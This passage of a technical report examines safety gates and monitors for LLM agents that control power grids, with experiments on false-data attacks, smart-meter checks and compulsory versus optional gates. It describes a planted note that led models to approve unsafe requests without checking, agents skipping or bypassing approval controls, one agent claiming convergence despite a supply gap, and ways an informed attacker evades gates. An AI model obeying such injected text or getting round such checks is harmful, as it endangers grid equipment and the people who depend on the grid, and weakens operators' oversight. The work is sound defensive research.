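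FirstEnergy's control room also lacked current information. Its alarm software had failed shortly after 14:14, and no operator noticed for over an hour. Some chart recorders kept scrolling but drew a flat line at the last value received. When a neighbouring utility called to report, correctly, that a shared line had tripped and reconnected, the operator dismissed the report and trusted the control room's outdated data, which showed no trace of the event.

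The task force lists four groups of causes, and MISO's outdated model belongs to only one of them. The others are FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its grid's weaknesses, its operators' lack of awareness of current conditions, and its failure to trim trees. The three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they hit overgrown trees. A correct model would not have predicted those contacts, because a line's rating doesn't account for the height of the trees beneath it.

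An automatic gate at MISO that required a fresh estimate would have rejected nearly every command that afternoon. If the gate had instead used the last good estimate, from 13:00, it would have kept approving commands even though the grid had since changed. Rafy recommends that gates check how old their measurements are, which would at least have revealed the problem.

Models of neighbouring networks still cause trouble. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports ten losses of state estimation or failure analysis in North America in 2024, up from six in 2023, and names the modelling of these networks as the main contributor. Companies have extended their models to cover more of their neighbours' equipment, which adds data that can be wrong. None of the 42 energy management system failures reported in 2024 caused a loss of generation, lines or customer load.

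### When the agent and the gate read the same data

MISO's staff had a warning because the estimator failed to solve, but other errors leave every program running normally. Qianxue Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* calls it a shared-evidence failure when false data or records lead a gate to approve a command that breaks a limit on the real grid. The agent usually reads the same data, so it proposes the command for the same reason the gate approves it.

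A second check adds protection only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose an agent and the gate each miss one unsafe command in ten. If their errors are independent, one in a hundred gets through. If both err because of the same false line rating, one in ten gets through, the same as with no gate.

Using different software doesn't solve this. Xia cites experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, found a similar effect with neural networks. They studied a chain of three learned programs on a simulated rural grid: one forecasts demand and renewable output, one estimates voltages, and a small language model controls the batteries and curtailment. One check they tested compared the forecast with those of five other neural networks.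 It caught only 19.4% of the forecaster's own errors in demand, because all the networks had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

### Why bad-data tests miss coordinated false readings

Control rooms already test their measurements. After the state estimator finds the grid condition that best fits the measurements, a program calculates the difference, or residual, between each measurement and the value the model gives for that condition. One common test sums the squared residuals, weighted by each instrument's accuracy. Another divides each residual by its expected size and takes the largest result. If either number exceeds a threshold, the program reports bad data.

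These tests work well when a single instrument is faulty. In the three-bus grid, with both generators at 45 MW, a meter on line 1–3 that reads 65 MW contradicts the readings at the generators, customers and other lines. But the tests check only whether the readings are consistent with each other and with the model. Security researchers have known since at least 2009 that if someone changes many readings together so that they fit a different but physically possible condition of the grid, the residuals can stay as small as before.

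Distribution grids, which deliver power to local customers, are especially exposed because they have few instruments. The estimator fills the gaps with load forecasts, which in Xia's study were typically wrong by 30%. When the data contain almost no other information about a solar plant's output, the estimate closely follows the reported figure. In that study, a false change in a plant's reported output typically changed the residual, the difference between the reported and estimated values, by only about 1% of the false change.

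Better tests can make false data harder to hide. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds constraints from the loops in the network. In DC power flow, the voltage angle differences around any loop must add up to zero. For the three-bus grid, this means F₁₂ + F₂₃ = F₁₃, whatever the generators do. On simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses, such constraints separated false readings from normal ones better than purely data-driven detection did. But the attacks in those tests were learned from data, and an attacker with an accurate model of the network could produce false readings that satisfy the loop constraints too. Most distribution feeders run without loops, so they have no such constraints.

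Old data pass these tests for a similar reason. A complete set of readings from an hour ago is consistent because it was once true. Bahi and Masrur report that their verifier, which compares the programs' messages with the measurements and a grid model, missed most messages that contained old data. A reliable time stamp would expose an accidental delay but not deliberately falsified data.

### An experiment with a hidden true grid

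Xia tested how a gate behaves on false data, using the setup described earlier. A model of a 123-bus feeder with 26 solar plants stands in for the real grid, and the gate has no access to it. The gate makes its predictions with a second model, the operator's twin, which is built from the operator's records.

Each case is a request to let two to five solar plants produce more after the operator had been holding them back. A solar plant pushes power back along the feeder, which raises the voltage nearby, and the highest permitted voltage is 1.05 times nominal. Xia sized each request so that the highest true voltage would be between 1.0505 and 1.065 times nominal in the unsafe cases and between 1.04 and 1.0495 in the safe ones. There are 1,654 requests, some with clean data and others with false readings or one of six kinds of error in the operator's records or settings. Xia also ran trials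 with language models, but the gate results don't depend on them, because every gate checked every request regardless of who might have proposed it.

In the main test, the attacker controls all the data that reach the operator through the solar plants' cloud service but can't alter the SCADA measurements or the customers' smart meters. The table compares eight gates, all using AC power flow. All except the plain twin also run bad-data tests, and the last three use readings from four smart meters near the expected voltage rise.

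| Gate | Unsafe approved, false readings | Unsafe approved, wrong phase in records | Safe refused, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain twin | 100% | 43% | 2% |
| Twin with bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Same, with 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Repeats the claim with fresh data from the solar plants | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Compares smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
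| Repeats the claim with smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Same, with a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

With true data, the twin with bad-data tests would have refused 99% of the unsafe requests in the attacked set. With the false readings, it approved nearly all of them. The bad-data statistic typically rose by 0.9, far less than the rise of about 30 needed to trigger an alarm. The twin also approved 83% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent, so the wrongly approved requests were not all borderline cases.

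The bad-data tests did help against a weaker attacker. When only the plants making the request sent false data, the gate with the tests approved 39% of unsafe requests, while the plain twin approved 97%. Accurate readings from the other plants contradicted the false ones.

### What a safety margin costs

An operator who distrusts the data might make the limit stricter. A 1% margin lowers the gate's limit from 1.05 to 1.04. In the test, the gate then refused every safe request, because each would bring the highest voltage to at least 1.04. This partly reflects how Xia chose the requests, and the same margin would block few safe requests when voltages are far below the limit. But an accurate check is most useful to the operator when the grid is close to a limit. Under attack, the gate with this margin still approved 22% of unsafe requests, because an attacker who knows the margin can lower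 the predicted voltage further.

A margin works better against ordinary errors. If every true rating is 20% below the recorded one, a gate that subtracts 20% from the recorded ratings will use the correct values. In the three-bus grid, this gate would block a command to open line 1–3 if line 2–3 could carry only 80 MW. But it would also block the command if line 2–3 could carry the full 100 MW, and the repair crew would wait unnecessarily.

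In Bahi and Masrur's simulation of 16 days, a filter that corrected every command to keep a voltage margin prevented all violations but discarded 50.0 MWh of renewable energy. An expert controller that knew the true state needed to discard only 30.0 MWh. Their own system, which applied the margin only when it had detected a suspicious message, also prevented all violations and discarded 32.7 MWh. Several simpler detectors, combined with the same corrections, came close to that result.

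The margin has to be calculated from realistic errors. Bahi and Masrur first calculated one from clean estimates. It was 0.0017 times the nominal voltage and was meant to cover 95% of prediction errors, but it covered only 33% at the moments when the system had to correct a command. The grid model was accurate, but the voltage estimate that went into it was not. A margin calculated from the errors at those moments was almost four times as large and covered 95.6% of the errors on the test days. During faults in the forecast or the voltage estimate, when operators would need the margin most, its coverage fell to 84%.

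### Three rules for using independent evidence

The gates that resisted the attack in Xia's study read smart meters whose data don't pass through the solar plants' cloud service. Their success depended on how they used the readings, and Xia summarizes this in three design rules.

**Check the claim instead of the estimate.** Suppose the state estimate gives a voltage of 1.036 at some bus, and the twin predicts that the request will raise it by 0.012. The result, 1.048, is within the limit. A smart meter at the same bus reads 1.041. The difference of 0.005 is less than two standard deviations of the meter's error, so a test that only compares the two numbers has no good reason to raise an alarm. But the request is safe only if the voltage afterwards is at most 1.05, and the gate can test that directly with the meter:

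y + Δv ≤ V_max

Here y is the meter reading and Δv is the predicted rise. Their sum is 1.053, so the gate refuses. In the experiment, comparing the meter readings with the estimate still left 58% of the unsafe approvals in place, while repeating the claim with the same readings left 3.2%.

Under this rule, if the meter reads too low by at most e and the twin underestimates the rise by at most η, the true voltage at that meter can't exceed V_max + e + η, no matter what the solar plants report. With e = 0.003 and η = 0.0008, the highest possible voltage there is 1.0538. This guarantee doesn't cover places without a meter.

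**It is safer to choose the meters by something the attacker can't influence.** Xia's gate picks the buses where the command will raise the voltage most, which depends mainly on the command and the network. When the gate instead picked the buses with the highest predicted voltages, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%. False readings can lower the prediction at exactly the bus that matters and so remove it from the list.

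**A trial step can test the twin's prediction when the records may be wrong.** Before approving a full request, the gate can carry out half or a quarter of it and watch the meters. If the twin predicted a voltage rise of 0.006 for half the request and the meters show 0.009, the full rise will probably be 0.018, not 0.012. Any constant meter error cancels out because it affects the readings before and after the step equally. The trial step helped against wrong records, which make the predicted rise wrong. It does nothing against false readings, which distort the present voltage but leave the predicted rise nearly correct. Under attack, a gate that used only the trial step approved 94% of unsafe requests.

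With all this in place, the gate refused 22% of safe requests when the data were clean. Most of the refusals came from meter error. A meter that reads 0.3% too high adds about 0.003 to the sum, enough to push a safe request with a true result of 1.048 over the limit. The gate without the trial step refused 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end between 0.75% and 1% away. Better meters would reduce both kinds of wrong decision. In the same gate, cutting the constant meter error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered refusals of safe requests from 36% to 9% and unsafe approvals under attack from 4.0% to 1.4%. Going from one meter to sixteen cut unsafe approvals from 19% to 0.2%, but raised refusals of safe requests from 11% to 37%, because every extra meter is another chance for an error to push a safe request over the limit.

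Xia suggests saving effort by reading the extra meters only when the predicted voltage is close to the limit. But the prediction starts from the state estimate, which an attacker may have lowered, so this shortcut would restore some of the dependence on the estimate that the meters removed.

### The same meters inside the state estimator

Control engineers might prefer to feed the four smart meters into the state estimator, which exists to combine measurements. Xia tested this with the same readings. Both gates were set to refuse about 10% of safe requests in a first batch of cases, and Xia then compared them on a second batch. Under attack, the gate that repeated the claim approved 8.4% of unsafe requests, and the gate that relied on the improved estimate approved 31.9%. (Both refused more safe requests in the second batch than intended, between 15% and 18%.)

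The estimator did worse because it fits all its measurements together, and readings from four untampered meters were outnumbered by dozens of false readings with similar stated accuracy. At the metered buses, the true readings typically undid only 16% of the attacker's change. In the example above, that would move the estimate from 1.036 to about 1.037. Adding the predicted rise of 0.012 gives 1.049, so the gate would still approve the request. Even with sixteen meters, this gate approved 15% of unsafe requests, about as many as the other gate approved with one meter.

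An operator can set the estimator to give the solar plants' data much less weight. With the best weight found in the first batch, unsafe approvals fell to 10.4%, which is not clearly different from 8.4%. But the operator must know in advance which source to distrust. When only the plants making the request sent false data, this estimator did better than the direct check by about eight percentage points, because it could still use accurate data from the other plants.

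### What still got through

The attacks so far were designed to fool the ordinary gate. Xia then assumed an attacker who knows how each gate works, including its exact settings and which meters it will read, and tested the gates on 300 new requests, 143 of them unsafe. The gate with smart meters and a trial step now approved 87% of the unsafe requests. The meters worked as intended, but the gate still calculated the expected voltage rise partly from what the solar plants reported about themselves, so false reports could make the rise look smaller than it was.

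The remedy was to calculate the rise from the operator's own settings for each plant. With that change, the attacker got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimator with smart meters and 36% for the version that gave the plants' data less weight. Only 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent got through. For an operator who expects a well-informed attacker, the 20% figure is more relevant than the 3.1% from the first test. Even 20% may be too low, since Xia's attacker chose from only 18 prepared attacks per case.

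Errors in the records were harder to guard against than the first attack, even though nobody was trying to hide them. A feeder has three phases, meaning three sets of wires with separate voltages, and many small solar plants connect to just one. If the records give the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. Smart meters then no longer provide independent evidence, because the operator uses the same records to work out which phase each meter is on. When the records had such errors, the gate with smart meters and a trial step approved 12% of unsafe requests. Many of these were approved because there was room for only a quarter-size trial step, which produced a discrepancy too small to distinguish from noise. The gate also refused 30% of the safe requests. Xia regards these refusals as correct, since an operator should investigate a model that doesn't match the grid.

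Larger errors were easier to catch. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the bad-data tests stopped every unsafe request, but they also stopped every safe one until someone corrected the records. MISO's estimator failed for much the same reason in 2003.

The study covers one feeder at single moments in time, and all the requests near the limit came from the part below one voltage regulator. It assumes that meter errors follow a simple random pattern and that the attacker can't reach the smart meters. The second assumption may not hold where the same company or network handles both smart meters and solar plants. Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for a planned increase in solar output but too slow for many emergencies.

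## Can the agent run the check itself, or must something outside enforce it?

In Xia's gate tests, every request went through the gate, whoever had proposed it. But in many published LLM agents for power grids, the agent runs the check itself, or a second agent in the same program does. This lets the agent repair a bad plan before anyone else sees it, but the check protects the grid only if nothing can bypass it.

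### Three places to put the check

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about a grid, such as which line failures would do the most damage. LLM agents plan the work, and conventional solvers do the calculations. The LLM's instructions forbid it to make up solver outputs and require it to call a tool for every number. The agent also checks each result before explaining it, for example by testing whether the solver converged and whether supply matches demand.

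A sample answer for the 118-bus test grid shows how this can go wrong. The agent reported 4,242 MW of demand but only 3,868 MW of generation, yet said the solution had converged and rated the convergence quality as good. It listed the 374 MW gap as a "notable issue" and suggested that the two totals might count load differently. That may be the explanation, but the result still passed the check. In another test, six language models named the five most critical lines on the same grid. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave a different list and a worst overload of 165%. All six used the same solver, so the difference probably came from which calculations the models ran or how they reported the results.

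No program outside the GridMind agent blocks its actions, so the agent could skip its own checks. The harm would be limited, because its tools can only solve and edit test cases. In Argonne National Laboratory's feature story *GridMind*, co-developer Kibaek Kim says that the system "doesn't replace operators".

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) assigns the checking to a separate agent. An LLM plans how to clear overloads and voltage violations by switching lines, placing batteries or cutting demand. An executor carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the grid, and a validator then runs a new analysis. If the plan fails, the validator restores the copy to its earlier state and asks for another plan. On test grids of up to 69 buses, four of the six language models cleared every violation, and the other two, which were smaller, succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases.

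The LLM can't change the result of a power flow calculation by arguing for its plan. But the validator is part of the same program as the planner, and nothing outside that program confirms the validator's decision. The published algorithm also lacks the rollback step that the paper's text describes. It stops when the violations are gone or when it runs out of attempts, and returns the altered grid in both cases. Anyone who connected it to real breakers would need to test the returned plan separately. Zhang and colleagues present the system as exploratory and not ready for production.

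*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* moves the check out of the LLM's reach. In this control-room system, built around a model of the Greek transmission grid, the LLM can produce only two things: a request to use a tool or a final answer. A layer of ordinary code treats both as data and applies four rules:

- Only nine listed tools may run.
- A request may take at most five steps.
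- Tools with side effects wait for an operator's approval.
- The code fills in the numbers in the results from stored data, and the LLM can refer to them only by labels such as F1.

The LLM can't switch this layer off. An administrator of the server could, and an operator could approve a bad request.

The researchers ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models. The models completed between 90% and 94% of the tasks, and none of the 1,416 runs broke a rule. They also switched off one control at a time while keeping the same model:

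| Control switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| Check of the arguments | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
| List of permitted tools | All 9 requests for unlisted tools got past the layer, then failed because no such tool existed |
| Operator approval | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
| Step limit | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, one with 14 tool calls |

With the whole layer removed, the model again carried out all 45 actions without approval, and only 39% of its answers backed every number with stored results. The layer took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

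These results are strong, but the claim they support is narrow. The tools that needed approval ran a simulated line outage or a forecast, so none of them could operate a breaker. A test program played the operator and approved the proposals automatically, so the runs don't show how carefully a person would read them. An approval ensures that the system runs exactly what the operator approved, which may differ from what the operator asked for. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the LLM proposed an outage of one line when the request had named two. The 1,416 runs also don't prove that the rules always hold. They support a 95% lower confidence bound of about 99.8% on how often the rules hold under the test conditions, and the researchers name formal verification of the layer as a next step.

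### What makes a check impossible to skip

In computer security, a check of this kind is called a "reference monitor". *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes* traces it to an October 1972 report for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson & Co. It stands between users or programs and the things they want to use, and enforces who may do what. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a NIST security control, lists three conditions: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every access goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

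For an agent that sends commands to a grid, these conditions lead to several practical requirements:

- **No credentials for the equipment.** If the agent has a password for an RTU, an attacker who takes over the agent can send commands directly. Isolating the agent's computer helps close other routes.
- **A closed command vocabulary.** The gate accepts a fixed list of commands with defined arguments, such as *TwinGridShield*'s four. It can't predict the effect of a command it doesn't recognise.
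- **One path to the actuator.** The breaker obeys only commands that come through the gate, whoever sends them.
- **Approval of the exact command.** The control-room system's single-use approval tokens, described earlier, meet this requirement. They expire after five minutes by default.
- **A tamper-evident log.** *TwinGridShield*'s fingerprinted log is an example. The control-room system keeps a detailed record but describes no such protection, so someone who controlled the database could rewrite it.

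A grid's state can change significantly in five minutes, and these tokens aren't tied to it. Suppose an operator approves opening line B, one of the three parallel lines from the beginning of this report, when the total flow is 90 MW. Four minutes later the flow is 120 MW. The token is still valid, but opening the line would now break the N-1 rule, because the remaining lines can meet that rule only up to a total flow of 100 MW. For physical equipment, the gate therefore has to repeat its calculation when it releases the command.

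The requirement that the monitor be small is the hardest to meet. Code that compares a command with a list can be short, but a gate that predicts flows depends on a numerical solver, a state estimator and a network model with thousands of entries. Engineers can split the work between a large program that checks the physics and issues a token, and a small program beside the equipment that carries out only commands with a matching token. The small program is much easier to verify, but it guarantees only that the large program approved the command, not that the command is safe.

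### Rules that no gate can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved a limit on all mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. If σ is a run of the system and Γ is the set of runs the rule allows, then Γ is a safety property when

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

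Here σ[..i] is the run up to step i. In words, every violation happens at a definite step, and nothing later can undo it. "Line A never opens while line B is out" is a rule of this kind. "Bus 3 eventually gets its power back" is not, because an outage that has lasted a week could still end tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect a violation.

A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. "Bus 3 gets its power back within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In one of its examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins. But it can't enforce a rule that a delivery must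 follow each request within three time units, because the passage of time alone can break that rule.

A grid gate can block a switching command but can only observe a storm or a rise in demand. It can therefore enforce "no released command has a predicted flow above 100 MW", but not "the flow never exceeds 100 MW". To get closer to the second guarantee, the gate has to refuse commands early enough that the grid can still return to safe limits, as with the recoverable set, or issue its own commands, as a shield does.

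Schneider's result also explains why a gate can't directly prevent prompt injection. Rules about information flow, such as "the agent never follows instructions hidden in an outage report", aren't safety properties, because whether one thing influenced another depends on what would have happened in other runs. A gate observes only one run, so it can't determine whether the agent would have proposed the same command without the hidden text. It can still block a command that is unsafe in itself. *TwinGridShield*'s text filter looked for the hidden instructions instead, and about half of the unsafe commands got through.

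### Permissions and budgets

Schneider notes that when several monitors work one after another, they enforce all of their rules together. Engineers can therefore write one program to enforce limits on an agent's authority and another to enforce physical limits.

Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (2026), presents a program of the first sort, called Agent-Lock. It supervises LLM agents in security operations centres, where staff respond to cyberattacks by isolating computers or disabling accounts. Agent-Lock refuses whatever its rules don't allow. It looks up how important the target is, whether the responsible people have approved a change, whether a maintenance window is open, and how many disruptive actions the agent has already taken. More than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds go to a human. Its strictest rule is

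block the action if it is disruptive and its target is in the most critical tier

Any computer missing from the inventory falls in the most critical tier. Addington proves that no action the agent carries out can disrupt a computer in that tier, even if an attacker has altered a log entry the agent reads. The proof assumes that the labels are right, that the attacker can't change the inventory or Agent-Lock's code, and that actions have no side effects beyond the modelled ones.

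In 50 synthetic incidents, each run five times, an agent without these rules took a harmful or incorrect action in 14% of the harmless cases and 22% of the adversarial ones. With Agent-Lock, both rates were zero, but the share of real threats the agent handled correctly fell from 98% to 94%. These runs tested rules on individual actions, so they provide little evidence about the limits on sequences.

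A utility could adopt the same kind of rule, such as "the agent may open two breakers an hour, with a valid work order, and never on line A". This would stop an agent from opening many breakers in quick succession. But the assumption about side effects fails on a power grid, because opening line B moves its flow to lines A and C. A command to open line B can therefore satisfy the rule and still put line A at risk. With 180 MW flowing, if line C fails after line B is opened, line A carries all 180 MW and its relay may disconnect it.

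A budget can also block the command that would save the grid. In the substation simulation described earlier, it took four load-shedding commands to keep the grid from breaking up. If such commands counted as medium-risk actions, Agent-Lock's limit would have made the fourth wait for a human when the grid had only seconds left. A limit in megawatts would be better than a count of actions, but it would still not account for where the megawatts flow. Such rules can define an agent's authority, but a utility also needs a physical check.

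### Language models that could choose whether to check

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* tests what language models do when nobody forces them to check. The models decided on requests to let solar plants produce more, on the same simulated feeder as the gate tests. They could use tools to run the state estimator, predict the effect of a request, read up to 12 independent smart meters and try out at most half of the request. They could then approve all or part of the request, reject it or pass it to a human.

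Xia ran 1,500 episodes with Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on 150 simulated cases. Some cases had accurate data, some had false readings from the solar plants, and some had a plant recorded on the wrong phase. Xia expected the models without a gate to fail in the same way as a gate that trusts the state estimate, because the models' tools showed them the same estimate.

Without a gate, the models read smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes. They often noticed that the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, and cut back or refused the request. With false readings and no further manipulation, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved all of these requests. The 174 decisions come from three models facing two attackers on 29 cases, so they are less varied than decisions on 174 separate cases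 would be.

Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar plants, that verification wasn't required. Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters at the plants making the request but none where the voltage would rise most. The note didn't affect Opus. In a simulated nuclear control room, red-teaming likewise led LLM operators to lose critical safety functions.

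Telling the models how to check didn't reliably help. With wrong phase records and no checking instructions, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus caused 4, 1 and 0 violations in 23 unsafe requests each. With the checking rules in the prompt, they caused 1, 4 and 2. These differences could easily be chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly let 6 of the 23 unsafe requests through, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

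Xia also applied the gate to the decisions the models had made without it. This removed seven violations, including all those caused by the note, and added none. It reduced useful output only slightly, because the models were already more cautious than the gate. In safe cases with accurate data, they allowed 68% to 76% of the requested increase, compared with 96% for the trusting script behind the gate.

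### The same gate, optional or compulsory

These comparisons mix who decides to check with how good the check is. A third study in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* separates the two by giving the models the gate itself as a tool. The tool issues a token for the exact power limits it has accepted. In the optional version, the simulated grid carries out whatever the model submits, while in the compulsory version it carries out only approvals with a matching token. Both versions use the same cases and meter readings, and their prompts differ by one sentence. Every case with false readings also includes the misleading note.

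Haiku and Sonnet each ran 298 episodes per version. Two scripts served as comparisons, one that submits only what the gate has accepted and one that never calls it.

| Who proposes | Gate | Episodes using the gate | Unsafe requests that broke the limit | Safe increase allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Optional | 93% | 10 of 164 | 77% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Compulsory | 99.7% | 12 of 164 | 72% |
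| Sonnet 5.5 | Optional | 100% | 11 of 164 | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Compulsory | 100% | 14 of 164 | 79% |
| Script that obeys the gate | Either | 68% | 11 of 164 | 77% |
| Script that never calls it | Optional | 0% | 72 of 164 | 97% |
| Script that never calls it | Compulsory | 0% | 0 of 164 | 0% |

Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce the models' violations. Violations rose slightly and useful output fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, but both changes are well within chance. Enforcement may add little when an agent is careful and has a good tool. Haiku skipped the gate in 7% of the episodes where it was optional, yet none of the 23 approvals that the two models submitted without a matching token broke the limit. If so, utilities would gain more from a better gate than from a stricter requirement to use it.

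The script that never calls the gate supports the opposite reading. Enforcement blocked all 72 of its violations, but also all its useful output, because the script never obtained a token. The same enforcement would protect the grid from a model that an attacker has taken over, or from a new version that no longer runs the check. An operator can't predict from one model's record how its replacement will behave.

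Attackers can also choose when to act and try more than once. Haiku skipped the optional gate in 9% of episodes when the note said checking was unnecessary. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 61% chance of at least one unchecked decision (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Not every unchecked decision is unsafe, but Xia's attackers didn't adapt their notes to the models, and an attacker who did might succeed more often. The study covers only one family of models.

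The two readings are compatible, because average results measure how a careful agent behaves, while a lock matters when the agent isn't careful. When commands can black out a town, the system should be designed for the careless agent, and that protection is worth losing a few percentage points of solar output. But a lock can't improve the gate's decisions. Apart from one tiny overshoot during a trial step, all of the models' violations came from commands the gate had accepted. Nearly all of them involved wrong phase records, mostly where the gate had room for only a quarter-size trial step. In the cases with wrong phase records, 44 of the 135 settings the gate accepted for the models after a quarter-size step were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size step.

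## Who writes the constraints, and what do they leave out?

Even with perfect records, a gate can approve a harmful command if nobody has written down the rule that the command breaks. The rules come from several sources, and most of their authors wrote them for people to read.

| Source | Who writes it | Example | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment ratings | Manufacturers and the utility's engineers | This line carries 100 MW | Weather and duration |
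| Reliability standards | Regulators and grid operators | The grid must survive the loss of any element | Which failures count as one |
| Operating procedures | Control-room staff | Reconnect these lines if the grid starts to oscillate | When to stop |
| Hazard studies | Engineers and operators who go through a plant part by part, asking what could go wrong | The pump must not start against a closed valve | Hazards nobody thought of |

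An experienced operator fills the gaps in the last column without much thought. For a program, someone has to fill them in advance.

### Turning one rule into a formula

For line 2–3 of the three-bus grid, the obvious translation of the rule "do not overload a line" is |F| ≤ 100 MW, which already reflects several decisions.

A constraint can limit the wrong quantity. Current heats a line, and carrying 100 MW at 90% of normal voltage takes about 11% more current than at normal voltage. A limit in megawatts is therefore too high when the voltage is low.

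Another concerns the weather. Suppose engineers chose 100 MW because the wire then settles at 75°C on a 25°C day, and any hotter wire would sag too far. In a simple heat balance with constant wind and no sun, the wire's temperature rise above the air grows with the square of the flow. At air temperature T, the limit is then

F_max(T) = 100 · √((75 − T) / 50)

On a 35°C day this gives a limit of 89 MW for line 2–3. Opening line 1–3 puts 90 MW on line 2–3, so the same command passes the check on the mild day but fails it on the hot one.

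Duration matters too, because a wire takes time to heat up. If r is its temperature rise above the air, then

τ · dr/dt = 50 · (F / 100)² − r

where τ describes how slowly the wire responds. With τ = 10 minutes and air at 25°C, a line that goes from 60 MW to 120 MW reaches 75°C after 9 minutes. A line that was already carrying 90 MW reaches it after 3.6 minutes. The rule "at most nine minutes above 100 MW" protects the first line but not the second.

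Finally, someone has to decide which failures the rule covers and what may happen after them. If the flow must stay below 100 MW immediately after any listed failure, operators have to leave much of the line's capacity unused. If 120 MW is acceptable for a few minutes, the gate has to establish that operators can reduce the flow in time. The rule then becomes:

for every failure c in the list C, there is a permitted series of corrections such that T + r_c(t) ≤ 75 at all later times t

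Line engineers supply the value 75, weather forecasters supply T, and the grid operator supplies the list C. The control room decides which corrections to permit. If any of them chose badly, a gate could enforce this formula perfectly and still let a line sag into a tree.

### A blackout within the voltage limits

On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. AI did not cause the blackout, but the event is a good test of written constraints because a panel of 49 experts spent months comparing what happened with what the rules required. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and calls it the first of its kind, caused by overvoltage.

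Voltage depends largely on reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce it and raise the voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, the grid had two episodes of slow power oscillations. Operators followed a protocol agreed between France and Spain, connecting more lines and reducing exports. This damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

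Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, a study since updated with the panel's final report, give details of the last minute that fit with ENTSO-E's timeline:

- 12:32:00 to 12:32:48: Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Their reactive power followed their output in a fixed ratio, so they also absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) less.
- 12:32:57: Protection disconnected 355 MW of generation near Granada, which had been absorbing 165 Mvar. The voltage rose further.
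- 12:33:16: Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: A further 928 MW disconnected in five provinces.
- 12:33:19: The frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The grid had been secure by most written criteria. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, points out that according to the final report, all the analyses had shown the system meeting every security criterion in the rules. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in this finding, but the voltage readings partly support it. When the Granada plants disconnected, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below the upper limits of 435 kV in Spain and 420 kV in Portugal.

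EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is less favourable, finding that voltages at several places had risen above the normal range and into the emergency range during the morning. EPRI, a US research institute, did the review for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which also have an interest in the outcome, and relied on the panel's earlier factual report. Both accounts can be right if the security criteria allowed operation in the emergency range.

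Even the 435 kV limit is open to interpretation. ENTSO-E notes that the Spanish regulator confirmed such voltages may occur "on occasion", while EPRI understands the regulator to allow continuous operation up to that level. A programmer would have to know which is correct. Duration also affects the incident statistics. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces a passage of the final report stating that the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it counts none for Spain's part of the overvoltage blackout.

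### How the cascade escaped the checks

The limits applied to the transmission grid, but many of the relays that disconnected plants measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer. If the grid voltage is V and the transformer is set to a ratio of n, the relay measures roughly V/n. At Granada, V was 1.045 times nominal. With a hypothetical n of 0.95, the relay would have measured 1.10 times nominal. Transformers can adjust this ratio, but each step typically takes 30 to 120 seconds, and some voltages rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

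The N-1 rule didn't help either. Red Eléctrica argues that the rules protect the grid against any single failure, whereas at least nine generation sites disconnected incorrectly, making this at least an "N-9" event. That is a fair account of what the rule required, but each disconnection made the next more likely by removing equipment that had been holding the voltage down. Someone listing possible failures who treated the disconnections as independent would multiply their probabilities, conclude that all nine together were extremely unlikely, and leave such a chain out.

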